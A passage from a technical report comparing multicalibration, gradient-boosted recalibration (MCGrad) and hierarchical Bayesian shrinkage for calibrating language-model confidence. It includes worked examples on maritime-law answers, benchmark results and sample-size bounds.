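The confidence for maritime-law answers stays at 74.3%, although only 60% of them are correct. This 14-point error is within the allowed 22 points. Nearly all the evidence for the 74.3% comes from other subjects, since 200 of the 210 citation answers are about history or medicine. Multicalibration has in effect pooled maritime law with other citation answers, without assuming that they are alike. An overseer who reviews answers below 80% confidence would still review the maritime-law answers, but one who reviews only those below 70% would release all ten.

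Without the citation group, maritime law would have received its own correction. Its initial error of 30 points is over the limit, so the algorithm would have moved its predictions to 60%. The overall Brier score would have been 0.085 instead of 0.080. Adding the citation group improves the predictions as a whole but leaves maritime law with a larger error.

A smaller tolerance helps only partly. With $\alpha = 0.0002$, the algorithm makes two more patches. The first raises history citations to 80%, which leaves the other citation answers too high, so the second lowers those to 69.1%. Maritime law citations are among them and stay at 69.1%. For them to reach 60%, $\alpha$ would have to be below about 0.00008, and the correction would then depend on only ten answers.

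### Overfitting and how to limit it

In practice, each patch estimates the share correct from a sample and sets confidence to that estimate. The sample gets smaller as the patches divide the answers among more confidence levels. The algorithm also looks for the largest gaps, some of which are large by chance.

Detommaso and colleagues tested plain patching with four language models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on six question sets. They asked each model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability of "True" as the confidence report. They learned the corrections from 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. On all six sets, plain patching had a worse Brier score than histogram binning, which ignores groups and replaces each report with the share of correct answers in its confidence bin. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions,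 patching scored 0.305 and binning scored 0.204.

One remedy is to patch larger sets of answers. The program corrects all medical answers with reports of 70% or less, or all those with reports of 70% or more, instead of only those at exactly 70%. If confidence is right on average in every such set, it is also right at each level, as long as accuracy changes smoothly with confidence. Suppose 250 answers are spread evenly over ten levels and accuracy is 85%. Accuracy estimated from the 25 answers at a single level has a standard error of 7 points, compared with 3 points for the 150 answers in the lowest six levels. Reports within such a set differ, so Detommaso and colleagues also replaced the constant shift with a slope and intercept on the log-odds scale.

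Another remedy is to stop early. The analyst sets aside part of the calibration set for validation and stops when a patch no longer lowers the Brier score on that part, or when the chosen set of answers is too small. The algorithm may then stop before every group is within the tolerance, which gives up part of the formal guarantee. For example, if the minimum size were 2% of the answers, maritime law could never have a patch of its own.

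A third option is to ask for less. Multiaccuracy requires only that average confidence equals the share correct in each group, whatever the confidence level, and a single regression achieves it:

$$q = C + \sum_g \lambda_g\, g.$$

Each group $g$ has a shift $\lambda_g$, and an answer gets the shifts of all the groups it belongs to. The program chooses the shifts that minimise the Brier score. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each shift is zero, so

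$$E\bigl[g\,(q - Y)\bigr] = 0,$$

which is the multiaccuracy condition for group $g$. A logistic version adds the shifts to the log-odds, which keeps the results between 0% and 100%.

In the running example, the shifts are −20 points for citations, +8.3 for history, +1.7 for medicine, −13.3 for mathematics and −10 for maritime law.

| Answers | Share correct | After patching | After the regression |
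|---|---|---|---|
| History, citation | 80% | 74.3% | 78.3% |
| History, other | 98% | 98% | 98.3% |
| Medicine, citation | 70% | 74.3% | 71.7% |
| Medicine, other | 92.5% | 90% | 91.7% |
| Mathematics | 76.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Maritime law | 60% | 74.3% | 60% |

The regression comes closer for nearly every kind of answer, partly because all the reports started at the same level. It cannot correct errors at different confidence levels that cancel out. If half a group's answers have 60% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other half have 95% confidence and 75% accuracy, the group's average confidence already equals its average accuracy, so the regression changes nothing. It also has no tolerance, so it matches the accuracy of the ten maritime-law answers exactly, including any part that is due to chance. The hierarchical model with a citation effect closely resembles this regression, and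 differs mainly in that it shrinks the shifts.

The next table shows how the methods performed on MMLU, averaged over the four models. Detommaso and colleagues formed groups by clustering for the Brier scores. The last column comes from their test in which a language model assigned the topic labels, and gives the unweighted average over the 16 true topics.

| Correction | Uses groups | Brier score | Mean squared calibration error by topic |
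|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.305 | 0.091 |
| Histogram binning | No | 0.230 | 0.032 |
| One slope and intercept | No | 0.228 | 0.027 |
| Plain patching | Yes | 0.252 | 0.041 |
| Patching with larger sets, slopes and early stopping | Yes | 0.225 | 0.023 |
| Multiaccuracy regression | Yes | 0.224 | 0.027 |

With the remedies, patching goes from the worst correction to one of the best. Most of the improvement comes from the larger sets, which on their own lowered the Brier score from 0.252 to 0.227. Using slopes without the larger sets worsened the score to 0.260.

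The table also shows that the groups added little. A single slope and intercept achieved about 95% of the largest improvement in the Brier score. The improved patching algorithm had a lower calibration error than that single correction in all 16 topics, but often only slightly. In law, the squared error was 0.126 before correction, 0.0096 with the single correction and 0.0085 with patching. An organisation whose reports are badly overconfident everywhere will get most of the benefit from the simplest method, and groups matter more for correcting the differences that remain.

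### Gradient boosting

Patching also becomes slow with many groups, because the program has to check every group in each round. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that learning a multicalibrated predictor for a family of groups is as hard as a standard learning problem, finding a rule in that family that predicts the outcome slightly better than chance. This suggests using a good general-purpose learning method for the search. MCGrad, the algorithm that Meta uses, searches with gradient-boosted decision trees, a sequence of small trees in which each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

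1. The program converts the reports to log-odds, $F_0$.

2. It fits a set of trees to the calibration data. The inputs are the features the user has named and the current prediction, and the output $h_t$ is a correction to the log-odds.

3. It adds the correction and rescales the result, $F_t = \theta_t\,(F_{t-1} + h_t)$, with a factor $\theta_t$ that is usually close to 1.

4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the log loss on a validation sample stops falling. Log loss is similar to the Brier score but penalises confident mistakes more heavily. If even the first round does not help, the program keeps the original reports.

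5. It fits the chosen number of rounds again on all the data.

One round is often not enough, because the corrections move answers to new confidence levels where new errors can appear. Tax and colleagues found that the best number of rounds was between 20 and 35 on four of the larger benchmark datasets. When they limited the method to one round, the multicalibration error more than doubled on six of 11 datasets.

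MCGrad also guards against small samples. By default, the sum of $q(1-q)$ over the answers at the end of each branch must be at least 20, where $q$ is the current prediction. Answers with predictions near 0% or 100% add little to this sum, so a branch needs more of them. This helps because a small sample of such answers may contain no errors. If every prediction is 90%, a branch needs about 222 answers. The 210 citation answers in the running example reach only 18.9, so MCGrad could not isolate them with its default settings.

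In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) explain in theory why this kind of boosting works. Older algorithms round the predictions at every iteration, so a poorly chosen grid can do more harm each time. Boosting needs to round only once, at the end. If the trees can add a correction for any group, the result is multiaccurate. If they can also restrict that correction to an interval of current predictions, the rounded result is multicalibrated for every group, not only on average over the groups. The final rounding is necessary for calibration at exact confidence levels. Without it, every answer might have a slightly different reported confidence, so the share correct at a given level could be 0% or 100%. Tax and colleagues avoid this problem by defining calibration over intervals of confidence.

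Their benchmarks use census, credit, marketing and medical datasets, with between 11,000 and 3.2 million cases each. On groups specified in advance, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by 54% on average. Another method based on boosted trees reduced it by 51%, so MCGrad's advantage over the best alternative is small when the groups are known. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduced it by 36%, and isotonic regression, which fits a single rising curve and uses no groups, by 16%. The other boosted-tree method and the Hébert-Johnson algorithm received the groups directly, while MCGrad received only the features that define them.

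In live tests on 27 models at Meta, Tax and colleagues found that MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling, the single slope-and-intercept correction, on 24 of them. On 120 models on another of the company's platforms, MCGrad lowered the ECE in 86% of cases, with a median change of −54%. The ECE rose by at least 7.6% in the worst tenth of cases, and by at least 26% in the worst tenth of a later round with 65 models. Most of the models they investigated had faulty data, such as training and test cases from different populations.

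These results show that the method works at scale, but they are weaker evidence about confidence reports. The 27 models were ensembles of decision trees, not language models. MCGrad could also use the features as well as the prediction, while Platt scaling uses only the prediction. In one model, MCGrad increased a measure of how well predictions separate positive and negative cases from 0.53 to 0.66. Platt scaling could not have done this because it keeps the predictions in the same order. Part of MCGrad's advantage therefore comes from separating the cases better.

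### Adding groups based on the model's reasoning

The same question arises with the reasoning groups of Fedorova and colleagues. They tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on four question sets, each with about 2,900 to 4,100 test questions. As in the 2024 experiments, the confidence report was the probability the model assigned to "True" when judging its own answer. The table gives Brier scores on the test questions.

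| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Histogram binning, no groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Patching, topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Patching, reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Patching, both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction from adding reasoning groups to topics | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

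Here patching by topic did better than histogram binning on every set, unlike plain patching in the earlier experiments. The gains from the reasoning groups also do not depend on the exact algorithm. With larger sets and slopes, adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the Brier score by about 5% to 13%.

The model answered 83.3% of the MMLU questions correctly, so reporting 83.3% confidence every time would have given a Brier score of 0.139, close to the 0.137 that histogram binning achieved. The original reports therefore contained almost no usable information about which MMLU answers were right, and histogram binning improved the score from 0.233 almost entirely by removing overconfidence. The further fall to 0.112 required new information, which came from the topics and the reasoning.

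Adding reasoning groups to the topic groups did not consistently improve calibration by topic. On MMLU, the mean squared calibration error by topic rose from 0.008 to 0.010, while the error in the worst topic fell from 0.031 to 0.030. On TriviaQA, the worst topic's error rose from 0.046 to 0.066. The reasoning groups help an overseer who needs better sorting of answers within a subject, but not one who only needs the average in each subject to be right.

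The worst topics can still have large errors after correction. On PopQA, the squared error in the worst topic fell from 0.436 with histogram binning to 0.090 with topic groups, which corresponds to a typical error of 30 percentage points. Some of this remaining error is due to chance, because the smallest topics have only about 40 test answers, divided among ten confidence bins.

Reasoning groups worked better than topics when Fedorova and colleagues applied a correction learned on one question set to another. Patching with both kinds of group gave a lower Brier score than patching with topics alone in all 12 pairings, and reasoning groups alone did better than the combination in 11. The correction by topic scored 0.272 when moved from MMLU to TriviaQA, compared with 0.184 for reasoning groups alone. Wording that signals doubt probably means much the same in any subject, whereas a topic learned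 on one question set may not exist in another.

The benefit was smaller in a safety test, where the model predicted whether people would label a response unsafe. Adding the ten reasoning questions to the topics lowered the Brier score only from 0.107 to 0.106. Five further questions written for this task lowered it to 0.102, but the squared calibration error in the worst topic rose from 0.068 with topics alone to 0.106.

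### Correcting the confidence of model judges

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (October 2026) applies MCGrad to language models that compare two answers and estimate how likely a person is to prefer the first. These judges often favour an answer because of its position, its length or the family of models that wrote it. The paper treats each bias as miscalibration in a group of comparisons. For example, if a judge favours long answers, its confidence is too high when it prefers the longer one.

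The judge was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model, and the data were five sets of 709 to 73,900 comparisons each. MCGrad received the judge's stated confidence and a compressed version of the difference between the two answers' embeddings, but not the groups themselves. The experiment divided each dataset into five parts, with all comparisons for the same prompt in the same part, and tested on each part in turn.

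MCGrad reduced the largest group error by a median of 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best results from methods designed to remove particular biases were reductions of 36%, 22% and 31%. Single corrections that also learn from human labels are a stronger baseline, but MCGrad had lower errors than these in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias. The judge's accuracy also rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, because some corrections moved its confidence across 50% and so reversed its choice.

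The paper's claim of no strong evidence of miscalibration in 12 of the 14 combinations after correction is weaker than it sounds, because it counts evidence as strong only when the ECCE is above 4.71 times the expected random variation. A calibrated judge would exceed that cutoff by chance about once in 100,000 times. In the running example, the largest ratio for any subject was 4.2 before correction, so even maritime law, with its 30-point error, would have passed this test.

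When MCGrad also received position, length and model family as features, the remaining error for length fell by another 32% on average. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* gives a theoretical reason. Without an explicit feature for a group, the algorithm protects it from miscalibration only to the extent that the embeddings capture either who belongs to the group or where the judge goes wrong. Adding the feature removes that dependence. A marine insurer should therefore ask for maritime law as an explicit feature, even if the algorithm can search for groups by itself.

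Naming groups does not make up for having little data. In the largest dataset, the remaining error for position was 2.8% without named groups and 2.6% with them. In the smallest, which has 709 comparisons, it was 13.4% without them and 12.5% with them. Each test on the smallest dataset used only about 140 comparisons, so part of the remaining error is probably due to chance.

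## What each guarantee promises and how much labelled data it needs

In the running example, six of the ten maritime-law answers are right. The pooled estimate for the subject is 76.7%, and its confidence after patching is 74.3%. Both numbers are compatible with their method's guarantee, because neither guarantee requires an accurate figure for maritime law in particular.

| | Hierarchical 95% interval | Multicalibration |
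|---|---|---|
| Promise | 95% of intervals contain the true accuracy | The calibration error in every listed group stays within a limit |
| What stays fixed | The formula and the priors | The list of groups |
| What it averages over | Subjects from the assumed distribution, and their answers | Answers within each group |
| What it assumes | Subjects differ in the way the model describes | Nothing about how subjects differ, but enough labelled answers |
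| Where it is weakest | A subject unlike the others | A rare group, or one missing from the list |

Both guarantees also assume that new answers come from the same source as the calibration set, which may stop being true once the system is in use. The multicalibration guarantee has a small probability of failing altogether, because the calibration set may be unrepresentative by chance.

Both guarantees apply to collections of answers rather than to single answers. Detommaso and colleagues point out that a given answer to a given question is already right or wrong, so its probability of being right may be just 0 or 1. Learning a separate probability for every possible answer would also require seeing all of them beforehand. A report of 75% on a maritime-law answer can therefore describe only a larger collection of answers, and the method determines which one.

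### Intervals that are right on average over subjects

An interval's coverage is how often it contains the true value. Hoff (2022), in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, explains why intervals can have 95% coverage on average but very low coverage for one group. Empirical Bayes methods estimate the common distribution from the data and then use it as the prior, so their intervals behave much like those of a full hierarchical model. In Hoff's example, the group means are normally distributed and the measurement errors are as large as the differences between groups. Coverage then depends on how far a group's true mean is from the average.

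| Distance from the average, in standard deviations of the group means | Coverage of the nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 4 | 11% |

The interval for an unusual group is too narrow, and it is centred in the wrong place because shrinkage has pulled it toward the other groups. Hoff notes that outlying groups are often the ones of most concern, such as counties with high levels of radon in homes.

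For the running example, the same calculation uses the earlier prior, which is centred on 85% and has the same weight as 20 answers. If a subject has ten answers and a true accuracy of 85%, the 95% interval contains the true accuracy in more than 99% of samples. If the true accuracy is 60%, the interval contains it in only 37% of samples. Even when exactly six of the ten answers are right, the interval starts at 60.3% and so narrowly excludes the true accuracy.

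Average coverage can also fall below 95% if the assumed distribution has the wrong shape. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) shows that nominal 95% intervals can have average coverage as low as 74% when the true effects are not normally distributed. The possible shortfall grows with the amount of shrinkage, so it is largest for subjects with few answers. The paper's remedy keeps the shrunken estimate but widens the interval enough to restore 95% average coverage for any distribution with the same variance. The method in *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2026) instead estimates the distribution's shape. Its average coverage approaches exactly 95% as the number of groups grows, but so slowly that four subjects are far too few. Both methods still guarantee coverage only on average across groups.

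Armstrong and colleagues defend this choice. They argue that an analyst who shrinks the estimates has already accepted worse results for some groups in exchange for better results overall, so it is consistent to accept the same trade-off for the intervals. This can make the intervals much shorter. In their study of how American neighbourhoods affect children's later incomes, the robust intervals were on average 12% to 25% as long as intervals without shrinkage. By contrast, if every group must have 95% coverage and the size of the measurement error is known, no method can shorten the usual interval by more than about 15% on average.

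A marine insurer would probably prefer the longer interval. *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage* (Yu and Hoff, 2016) offers a compromise that uses data from the other groups to shape each interval but keeps 95% coverage for every group, however unusual. On radon measurements from 82 Minnesota counties, its intervals were narrower than the usual ones in 77 counties, and the usual ones were 30% wider on average. The method assumes normally distributed measurements within each group, so it does not apply directly to ten answers marked right or wrong. For those, the Wilson interval of 31% to 83% is a simple alternative that uses no data from other subjects.

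### How shrinkage leaves a group miscalibrated

A short derivation connects the two frameworks. Suppose a logistic fit gives a group of $n$ answers its own effect $u$ on the log-odds, and the prior on $u$ is normal with mean zero and variance $t$. With the rest of the model fixed, the best value of $u$ maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[Y_i\ln q_i + (1-Y_i)\ln(1-q_i)\bigr] - \frac{u^2}{2t}.$$

The sum measures how well the predictions $q_i$ fit the outcomes, and the last term is a penalty for moving $u$ away from zero. Raising $u$ slightly changes the fit to each answer at the rate $Y_i - q_i$ and changes the penalty term at the rate $-u/t$. At the maximum these rates add up to zero, so

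$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - q_i) = \frac{u}{tn}.$$

The left side is the group's share correct minus its average prediction. If $u = -1$ and $t = 0.5$, the predictions are 20 points too high for a group of 10 answers and 0.7 points too high for a group of 300. In practice $u$ also changes with $n$, because the penalty has less effect on the fit when there is more data. If $t = 0.5$ and the prior for maritime law is centred on the log-odds of 85%, six right answers out of ten give $u = -0.69$ and a prediction of 73.9%. With 180 right out of 300, the same share, the prediction is 60.9%. A full Bayesian fit averages over many values of $u$ instead of using only the best one, so it satisfies the equation only approximately.

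Without the penalty, the right side is zero, so the fit is multiaccurate, like the regression on group shifts described earlier. The penalised fit is multiaccurate to within a tolerance, and multiplying both sides by the group's share of all $N$ answers, $n/N$, gives that tolerance as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - q_i) = \frac{u}{tN}.$$

The result does not depend on the size of the group. With 1,000 answers, $t = 0.5$ and no effect larger than 2 in absolute value, every group meets a tolerance of 0.004. That allows an average error of 0.7 percentage points in history, which has 60% of the answers, and 40 percentage points in maritime law, which has 1%. Both methods therefore allow larger errors in rare groups, the hierarchical model because of its prior and multicalibration because of its definition.

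*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) proves a similar result for a penalty proportional to the absolute size of each effect. The tolerance then equals the strength of the penalty, whatever the effects turn out to be, so an analyst can choose the tolerance in advance.

These comparisons measure the gap between predictions and the labelled answers. The unpenalised fit matches the observed 60% exactly, but with ten answers that 60% has a standard error of 15 points. Shrinkage leaves a gap of about 14 points, which is no larger than the noise that shrinkage is meant to reduce. That gap is a real error only if maritime law differs from the other subjects.

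### The cost of treating every subject separately

Binning each subject separately gives a guarantee that needs neither a common distribution nor an overlapping list. The analyst applies histogram binning within each subject, with at least $b$ answers in each bin. Each combination of subject and bin is a cell. Manggala and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in every cell at once is at most

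$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\bigl(2N/(b\delta)\bigr)}{2(b-1)}}.$$

By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the probability that a cell's share correct differs from its true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2(b-1)\varepsilon^2}$. There are at most $N/b$ cells, so the probability that this happens in at least one cell is at most $N/b$ times that bound. Setting this product equal to $\delta$ gives the formula. It has $b-1$ instead of $b$ because the same answers also determine the bin boundaries.

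The theorem requires independent answers, subjects that the analyst defined beforehand, at least $b$ answers in each subject, and no ties in confidence. Language models often report the same few numbers, so the program breaks ties by adding tiny random amounts to the confidences. With 100 cells, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.1, $\ln 2000 = 7.6$ and $b$ must be at least 382. That makes 38,200 labelled answers in total if they are spread evenly over the cells.

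| Cells | Largest error | Failure probability | Answers per cell | Answers in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 266 | 2,660 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 382 | 38,200 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 497 | 49,700 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1,522 | 152,200 |

Halving the error requires four times as many labelled answers, while reducing the failure probability tenfold requires only 30% more. Adding cells barely changes the number of answers needed per cell, but the total grows with each cell added.

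Manggala and colleagues use a plot of the formula to suggest about 300 answers per cell for a calibration set of 1,000, 400 for one of 5,000 and 500 for one of 20,000. A set of 1,000 answers is then enough for only three cells, fewer than the number of subjects in the running example. Elsewhere they mention a minimum of 50 answers per cell. With that minimum, the guarantee for their MMLU data would allow errors of up to 29 points at a failure probability of 0.1.

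Actual errors are usually much smaller than the bound, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any accuracy, including 50%, where the share correct varies most. If accuracy is about 85% in every cell, a normal approximation gives roughly 140 answers per cell instead of 382.

Labels from another language model add a further term $\nu$, the largest difference between the judge's average label and the true accuracy at any confidence level. The lenient judge in the earlier example marked 71% of maritime-law answers correct when 60% were. With labels like these, no number of answers could guarantee an error below 11 points in that subject. Manggala and colleagues' hierarchical version has the same term because it bins the regression's fitted values instead of the true labels. In that version, $\nu$ depends on how well the regression fits, and the analyst has to estimate it from answers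 not used in the fit.

### How the cost grows when groups overlap

Separate binning does not work for overlapping groups. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (Collina and colleagues, 2026) was the first paper to show how the number of answers multicalibration needs in the worst case grows as the allowed error $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The error is the largest value, across all groups, of the ECE within a group multiplied by that group's share of all answers.

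Plain calibration needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ labelled answers, because a system can satisfy it by estimating only its overall accuracy and reporting that number as its confidence in every answer. Multicalibration needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ if the number of groups can grow, even very slowly, as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

The proof of the larger data requirement uses an artificial example with about $1/\varepsilon$ kinds of question, where accuracy rises in uneven steps from one kind to the next. The groups are chosen so that together they reveal nearly any place where predictions go from too high to too low. This prevents a system from giving several kinds of question the same confidence and letting their errors cancel. It has to learn about $1/\varepsilon$ separate accuracies, each to within about $\varepsilon$, and each takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ labelled answers,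 for a total of about $1/\varepsilon^3$.

With a fixed list of groups, the number of labelled answers needed is again on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Each answer has a pattern of group memberships, such as "history, asks for a citation". A list of $k$ groups allows at most $2^k$ patterns, and estimating the accuracy of each pattern separately takes on the order of $2^k/\varepsilon^2$ answers. In the running example, five groups allow 32 patterns, but only six occur, so $2^k$ can be replaced by six.

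Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, settled how many labelled answers are needed for an intermediate guarantee, which combines calibration over all answers with multiaccuracy in each group. It needs about $1/\varepsilon^{5/2}$ answers if the system may randomize its reports, and about $1/\varepsilon^{8/3}$ if it may not. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows how the requirements grow but can't be used to plan sample sizes.

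| Guarantee | Order | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain calibration | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 100 | 400 | 10,000 |
| Calibration and multiaccuracy, random reports | $1/\varepsilon^{5/2}$ | 320 | 1,800 | 100,000 |
| Calibration and multiaccuracy, fixed reports | $1/\varepsilon^{8/3}$ | 460 | 2,900 | 215,000 |
| Multicalibration, six patterns | $6/\varepsilon^2$ | 600 | 2,400 | 60,000 |
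| Multicalibration, growing list | $1/\varepsilon^3$ | 1,000 | 8,000 | 1,000,000 |

The lower order for a fixed list, $1/\varepsilon^2$ rather than $1/\varepsilon^3$, reduces the labelled data needed only if the list produces few patterns. Four subjects and ten further attributes can produce 4,096 patterns, and $4096/\varepsilon^2$ exceeds $1/\varepsilon^3$ until $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00025, which is far more precision than a review scheme needs. An analyst with many overlapping attributes is therefore better off using a multicalibration algorithm than estimating each pattern separately.

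### Reports that do not depend on chance

The methods that first achieved $1/\varepsilon^3$ produce randomised predictors, which may report different probabilities for the same answer on different occasions. This complicates oversight, because with an escalation threshold of 75%, the same answer could go to a reviewer one time and straight to a client the next. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, add that randomness makes predictions harder to audit and reproduce, and that two identical people could get different predictions by chance.

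Making a randomised predictor's choices once and keeping them does not always preserve calibration. Noarov and Roth give an example with two equally common questions, one that the system always answers wrongly and one it always answers correctly. For the wrong answer, a randomised predictor reports 1/3 two thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise. For the correct answer, it reports 2/3 two thirds of the time and 1/3 otherwise. A third of the answers with a report of 1/3 are then correct, as are two thirds of those with a report of 2/3, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. But any fixed assignment of these two values to the questions has a calibration error of at least 1/6.

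The difficulty comes from questions that make up a large share of the data. Their solution uses the fact that such questions also appear repeatedly in the calibration set. For each one the algorithm computes an interval around its accuracy, narrower the more often the question appears, and restricts the random reports to values near that interval. Little can then go wrong when the algorithm fixes the random choices. The result always gives the same answer the same report and needs on the order of

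$$\frac{1/\varepsilon + \ln|G|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

answers for a list of $|G|$ groups. Earlier deterministic methods needed about $1/\varepsilon^6$. Long lists are cheap under this formula. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, going from 10 groups to 1,000 raises the requirement by about a fifth.

### Groups that nobody can list, and the difficulty of auditing them

Some guarantees cover more groups than a program can check one by one, such as every group that a small decision tree can describe. Algorithms for these classes use a learning routine to search for the group with the largest weighted error. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, October 2026) gives such an algorithm that needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^3$ answers, where $d$ measures how rich the class of groups is. Earlier algorithms of this kind needed $1/\varepsilon^7$ or more. The new algorithm can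 also produce deterministic reports if a computer can put the possible inputs in some order.

Checking someone else's predictor can be harder than learning a good one. To find the multicalibration error, an auditor looks for the group with the largest total error, adding up the absolute size of the error at each confidence level. The learning routine can add up only signed errors, so the auditor has to guess whether reports are too high or too low at each level. Ten levels give 1,024 combinations of guesses, which is manageable, but 100 levels give about $10^{30}$. Okoroafor proves that no efficient algorithm can estimate the error for every class of groups, even to within a small constant factor, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. A faster method needs fewer than 400 searches for 100 levels, but its estimate can be too low by a factor of ten.

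This result matters to a regulator or customer who has to judge a claim of calibration in every group of some very large class. Such a claim may be true but impractical to verify, so a customer should ask for a list of named groups. The result does not affect an organisation with a short list, because a spreadsheet can compute every gap. Five groups and ten confidence levels, for example, make 50 gaps.

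Having enough labels can be a problem even for a single group. *The Verification Tax* (2026) studies how precisely anyone can measure calibration error when wrong answers are rare. If most reports are close to the model's accuracy, the smallest achievable measurement error is on the order of

$$\left(\frac{L\,r}{m}\right)^{1/3},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $r$ is the share of wrong answers, $m$ is the number of labelled answers, and $L$ limits how quickly the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. Measurements get more precise as $r$ falls, but not in proportion to it. Suppose the overseer always wants to know the calibration error to within the same fraction of the error rate. When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, that takes about 100 times as many labels.

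### From worst-case rates to a labelling budget

The running example is much easier than the staircase. If the shares correct in its six patterns are the true accuracies, a new sample of 1,000 answers would estimate them with an average error of about 1.7 points, weighting every answer equally. Treating $1/\varepsilon^3$ as the exact sample size would give an error of 10 points for the same 1,000 answers. Real subject areas are probably closer to the running example, because nobody picks them to expose every possible coincidence of errors.

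A low average error can include a large error in a small group. Maritime law has an expected error of 12 points in this calculation, but it adds only 0.12 points to the average of 1.7 because it has 1% of the answers. The formal results also weight each group by its share of the answers. To guarantee an error of at most 10 points in maritime law, an analyst would have to set $\varepsilon$ to 0.001, which corresponds to six million answers with six patterns and a billion with a growing list. Most of that labelling would go to subjects that don't need it, since the same tolerance requires history to be accurate to within 0.17 points.

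Deliberately collecting questions from a rare subject requires far fewer labels than random sampling. If accuracy in maritime law is about 60%, 92 labelled answers estimate it to within 10 points with 95% confidence. Maritime law makes up 1% of all questions, so a random sample would need about 9,200 labelled answers to include that many. An organisation that collects maritime-law questions deliberately needs only the 92, or 460 for the same precision at each of five reported confidence levels. In any correction that combines subjects, such as patching, the analyst then has to weight the maritime-law answers back to their normal 1%, or maritime law would be over-represented in the citation group compared with its users' questions.

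## Testing the two methods against each other and combining them

There appears to be no published test of hierarchical Bayesian recalibration against multicalibration on language model confidence. Researchers have compared each method with simpler corrections, and a few have combined the two methods. An organisation that has to choose between them will need to test both on the same answers, because worst-case bounds do not show which gives better probabilities from the labels it has.

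### Setting up a fair comparison

Both methods should use the same confidence reports, calibration set and list of groups. The test should also include a single logistic curve for all subjects as a baseline, because it takes almost no effort to fit and often achieves most of the improvement.

The analyst divides the labelled answers into one part for fitting, one for tuning and one for testing. The tuning part is for choosing the hierarchical model's priors and the patching algorithm's tolerance, minimum group size and stopping rule. Both methods should get about the same amount of tuning. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, keep all answers to one prompt in the same part, since a model often repeats its mistakes when it answers a prompt again. They also ask analysts to state in advance which labels each method learns from and which information it needs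 when it is used.

One split can make either method look better by luck, so the analyst repeats the whole procedure, including tuning, on several random splits. The splits reuse the same answers, so even if their results agree closely, the result may differ on new answers.

The two methods may also score too similarly to tell apart. In the running example, patching with the citation group lowers the Brier score from 0.0900 to 0.0800. If the shares in the example are the true rates, about 430 test answers give an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. A hierarchical model that also takes into account whether a question asks for a citation scores 0.0794. Detecting the difference between 0.0794 and 0.0800 would take about 25,000 test answers.

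Dey and colleagues offer a cautious rule for deciding whether to adopt a correction at all. For each new labelled prompt $j$, let $D_j$ be the squared error with the correction minus the squared error without it, and let $B$ be the largest size that this difference could have. The analyst computes

$$E = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\ \prod_{j=1}^{n}\left(1 - s\,\frac{D_j}{B}\right)$$

for a few fixed values of $s$ between 0 and 1. The product works like a gambler's capital, with $s$ as the share staked on each prompt. If the correction is no better than the original reports, the expected capital never exceeds its starting value of 1, so the chance of reaching 40 is at most 1 in 40. With two candidate corrections, adopting only one that reaches 40 keeps the risk of a false improvement below 5%.

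For the patches in the running example, the rule gives about 12 after 300 new answers in the same proportions and about 88 after 500, so 300 would be too few. Dey and colleagues repeated the choice on 47,400 splits of their data. Using their rule led them to adopt a correction with lower error on test data in 43% of the splits, compared with 15% for a more conventional statistical test.

### When one method sees more than the other

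In many comparisons, one method uses an attribute that the other doesn't. The next table shows how much this matters in the running example. The hierarchical model is logistic, with a prior variance of 0.5 for differences between subjects. In the second row, it also includes a single citation effect shared by all subjects. The Brier scores are computed on the calibration set, so they show the value of the information, not how well either method would do on new answers.

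| Information available | Hierarchical model | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| Subject only | 0.0855 | 0.0853 |
| Subject and "asks for a citation" | 0.0794 | 0.0800 |

The two methods are nearly equal within each row. But an analyst who gave the citation attribute only to the patching algorithm would compare 0.0800 with 0.0855 and conclude that multicalibration was clearly better. An analyst who gave it only to the hierarchical model would conclude the opposite, by an even larger margin.

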